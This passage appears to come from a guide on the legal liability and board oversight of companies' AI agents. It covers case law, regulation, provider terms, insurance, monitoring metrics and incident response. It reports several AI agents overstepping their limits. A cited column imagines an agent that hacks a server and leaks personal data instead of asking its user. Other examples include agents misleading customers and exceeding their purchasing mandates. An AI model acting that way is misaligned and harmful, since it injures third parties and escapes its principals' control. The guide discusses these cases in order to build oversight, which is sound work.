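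With the split, she would still be investigating her own decision after a serious loss. Someone else should lead that inquiry, such as an outside lawyer who had no part in the mandate.

### Directors' duty to monitor

In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the English High Court held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. The court disqualified directors of Barings who had failed to properly supervise Nick Leeson, an employee whose unauthorised trades ruined the bank. A board that left an AI purchasing agent entirely to the technology team could face the same criticism.

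Delaware's rule is easier on directors. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders have been able to sue directors for failing to monitor the company, but they must show bad faith, which usually means that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas. A general counsel who hears repeated reports of an AI agent misleading customers should therefore pass them on.

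These cases mostly concern broken laws and dangerous products, and courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks, such as buying too much oak. A sales agent that deceives thousands of consumers is much closer to the cases that have succeeded.

Regulators have started to describe how companies should supervise AI agents. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval and beyond the scope or authority the user intended. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions, limiting what they can do and deciding where a person should be involved. The report creates no new legal duties and does not apply to companies FINRA doesn't oversee, but it would help anyone arguing that a brokerage's directors knew of the danger.

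The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable because a company could stop being morally bound. He is right about enforcement, but a company that announces a board committee and never convenes it might still have trouble explaining this to its shareholders. The accord places no duty on companies that only use the signatories' products.

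### Singapore's guidance and an American bill

Singapore has gone further than most countries in advising companies that use agents. In January 2026, its government launched a governance framework for agents that recommends technical and non-technical safeguards. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), calls the framework the first in the world to give enterprises a comprehensive guide. On 20 May, the government issued an updated version and a separate discussion paper on who should pay when an agent causes harm.

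More than 20 members of Singapore's legal community contributed to IMDA's discussion paper, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*. The paper deals with civil liability and makes no specific policy recommendations (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents*, 2026). A company can therefore use it to identify the difficult questions but not to answer them.

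The Business Times column *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, by the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, gives the example of a woman who tells a personal assistant agent to book her a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning record shows that it would normally have asked her first, but went ahead because she was probably asleep and the class might fill up.

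The people whose data leaked had no contract with anyone involved, so no clause between the user and the vendor can limit their claims. They would have to show that someone was careless, which is difficult when one company built the model, another built the tools around it and a third ran the server. The columnist considers making certain parties pay regardless of fault, but notes that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would then owe as much as one that didn't. He concludes that the important question is whether a business can show it acted as a sensible one would have. The furniture maker's evidence would consist mostly of the mandate, the logs and the recorded reasons.

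In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), published on 9 November, still describes it as a bill that might pass, so it imposes no duties yet. It would extend provisions of the federal computer-hacking law to anyone who knowingly operates an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. (Senator Mark Warner's "AI AGENT Act", introduced in July, is a different bill.)

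The Hawley-Murphy bill would not help or harm a company whose agent buys too much oak. It could matter if the agent found a supplier's password in an old email and used it to check the supplier's stock. The company would then be the operator, and might have to show that it had not knowingly run an agent that did such things.

Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that a California statute already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can presumably still argue that they took reasonable care, or that something else caused the harm.

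### What AI providers accept responsibility for

AI providers put most of this risk on their customers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give agentic features, and are responsible for the actions and transactions those features carry out. Customers must also provide oversight suited to the task, which includes setting "appropriate limits" and reviewing actions.

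OpenAI promises business customers some protection against claims that its models' output infringes somebody's intellectual property. That would not help the furniture maker in a dispute over unwanted oak. The protection also lapses if the customer ignored relevant safety features, and it does not cover test versions of a service. The service terms prevail if they conflict with the customer's main agreement, so a company that negotiates a better clause in the main agreement should make sure that the clause expressly overrides the service terms.

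Meta's terms are harsher in one respect. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that the commercial terms that took effect on 30 October 2026 make businesses "solely responsible" for the risks of Meta's AI features. Separate terms require businesses to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of its Business Agents, which can answer customers on WhatsApp. If an agent misstates the furniture maker's refund policy, the furniture maker may have to compensate the customer and also pay Meta's legal costs. The article says these terms may not always be enforceable, but advises businesses to plan as though they will be.

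A provider's rules can also restrict what goes into a mandate. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic now requires a person with authority to review and change its Claude models' recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies its high-risk requirements to uses that pose an elevated risk of harm to individuals, so they might affect an agent that decides whether to settle injured customers' claims but are unlikely to affect one that buys varnish. Anthropic can suspend a customer it suspects of violating the policy, which would stop the customer's agent and leave nobody assigned to its open offers.

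A customer that has lost money will look for a way around the provider's cap on liability. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each but gets into a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The customer spends $100,000 instead of $1,000. If the provider's liability is capped at $24,000, the customer might argue that the error was gross negligence, which many contracts exclude from the cap.

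The provider has a good reply if the customer set no daily cap, because terms like OpenAI's make limits the customer's job.

### What insurance covers

Ordinary business insurance covers very little of the cost of an unwanted contract, because insurers don't usually pay for bad purchases. If the furniture maker owes $40,000 for oak, it has also received oak worth that much.

- General liability insurance pays when the company injures someone or damages their property.
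- Cyber insurance pays mainly for intrusions and data breaches. It might respond if an outsider had hacked the agent, but probably not if the agent misread a pack size.
- Professional liability insurance covers claims by clients over faulty services, so it is more relevant to a consultancy than to a company that makes tables.
- Directors' and officers' insurance pays to defend senior people whom shareholders or regulators sue. It doesn't pay the company's timber bill.

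Insurance might cover part of an unwanted indemnity. Liability policies generally exclude obligations that a company takes on by contract, but the standard American policy makes an exception for some promises to cover another business's liability for injuries. If the purchasing or sales agent agreed to cover injuries caused by a hotel's staff, the insurer might have to pay. But a policy limit of $1 million would leave the company owing $9 million on a $10 million claim, and it would still be bankrupt.

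Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, so a company should check whether its next renewal includes one. Some insurers sell specialist cover. Munich Re, for example, has for several years insured against AI systems performing below an agreed level. To get a sensible price for such cover, a company needs to know how often its system makes mistakes, which many legal teams don't track.

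### The figures that senior people should see

In an exercise at the Harvard workshop, an invented drug company closed contracts 40% faster with AI and more than 90% of its lawyers used the tools, yet its general counsel could not prove to the board that they worked. Neither figure measured the quality of the contracts. Of the real legal departments surveyed, fewer than 5% measured AI systematically by its output, and about three-quarters received no comprehensive information from their vendors on accuracy, quality or financial return. The furniture maker will have to collect these figures itself.

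One page a month should be enough for the purchasing agent. These results and thresholds are invented.

| Figure | This month | When to narrow the mandate or suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value of orders that no person had seen | $41,000 | It passes $50,000 twice in a month |
| Serious errors in a random sample | 0 of 100 | One error that nobody can explain |
| Planted errors that buyers caught | 14 of 20 | Fewer than 10 of 20 |
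| Longest time from a bad order to its discovery | 1 working day | More than 2 working days |
| Blocked orders that buyers then approved unchanged | 52 of 60 | Fewer than 30 of 60 |
| Agents running without a current mandate | 1 | Any, until someone approves a mandate or switches the agent off |

Discovery time is limited to two working days to match a two-day notice period for rejecting unexpected orders. The chief executive should see the whole page. The board needs to be told the first figure, any serious incident and any decision where the chief executive overruled the head of legal.

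Some events should narrow the mandate before the monthly figures arrive, such as a sharp move in timber prices or the departure of the buyer who handled escalations. After she leaves, the agent works as before, but nobody answers when its blocked orders are escalated.

Widening an agent's mandate requires better evidence than a few months without problems. If the head of purchasing wants to raise the cap on each order from $10,000 to $15,000, a clean record on $3,000 orders is weak evidence of how the agent would handle larger ones. The drafts that the program blocked for being slightly above $10,000 are more useful, because they show what the agent would have ordered under the higher cap.

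Sixty of those drafts approved unchanged would not be enough to justify dropping the buyer's check. If a bad order of this size costs $3,000 on average, and a $24 check catches 80% of bad orders, the check saves more than it costs only when more than 1% of drafts are bad. Showing that the agent's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 drafts in a row without an error. The company should also plant some errors among the drafts, because buyers who approve everything would produce the same record as buyers who check carefully and find nothing wrong.

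### The first day after an unwanted commitment

A buyer finds that the agent has ordered $40,000 of oak when the factory needed $4,000 worth. The program that should have blocked the order had the wrong pack size in its price list. The supplier has confirmed the order but hasn't shipped it.

1. The buyer suspends the agent and takes over its open offers and deadlines.
2. The technology manager copies the logs, the price list and all messages with the supplier before anyone corrects the price list.
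3. The head of purchasing tells the warehouse to set aside any oak that arrives and tells accounts not to pay for it yet. Using the oak could ratify the order.
4. The head of legal reads the contract and sends the supplier a notice, preferably before noon.
5. The technology manager searches for other orders that relied on the same pack size.
6. The head of finance notifies the software vendor and the insurer, since many policies require prompt notice even of a claim that may never come.

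The notice needs careful wording. If the contract lets the company reject unexpected orders, the head of legal should state plainly that it rejects this one, and name the clause. Without such a clause, a flat refusal to pay could itself be a breach if the order turns out to be binding. She might then write:

> Our automated system ordered $40,000 of oak from you on Friday. We believe the quantity is an error and we reserve our rights. Please do not cut or ship the oak until we have spoken.

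A person should write and send this, because an AI assistant might add an apology that admits the order was valid.

The head of purchasing should then telephone the supplier. If it offers to cancel the extra $36,000 worth for a 10% charge, the company would pay $3,600, which is probably less than a lawyer would charge to argue about mistake, and it would keep a supplier it needs. The head of legal should check that the settlement does not also release the software vendor.

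The chief executive should hear about the order the same day, because it exceeded the mandate and its cause could affect other orders. Someone should record by that evening what the company decided, why, and who decided it. The agent stays off until the technology manager can reproduce the error and show that the ordering program now blocks it.
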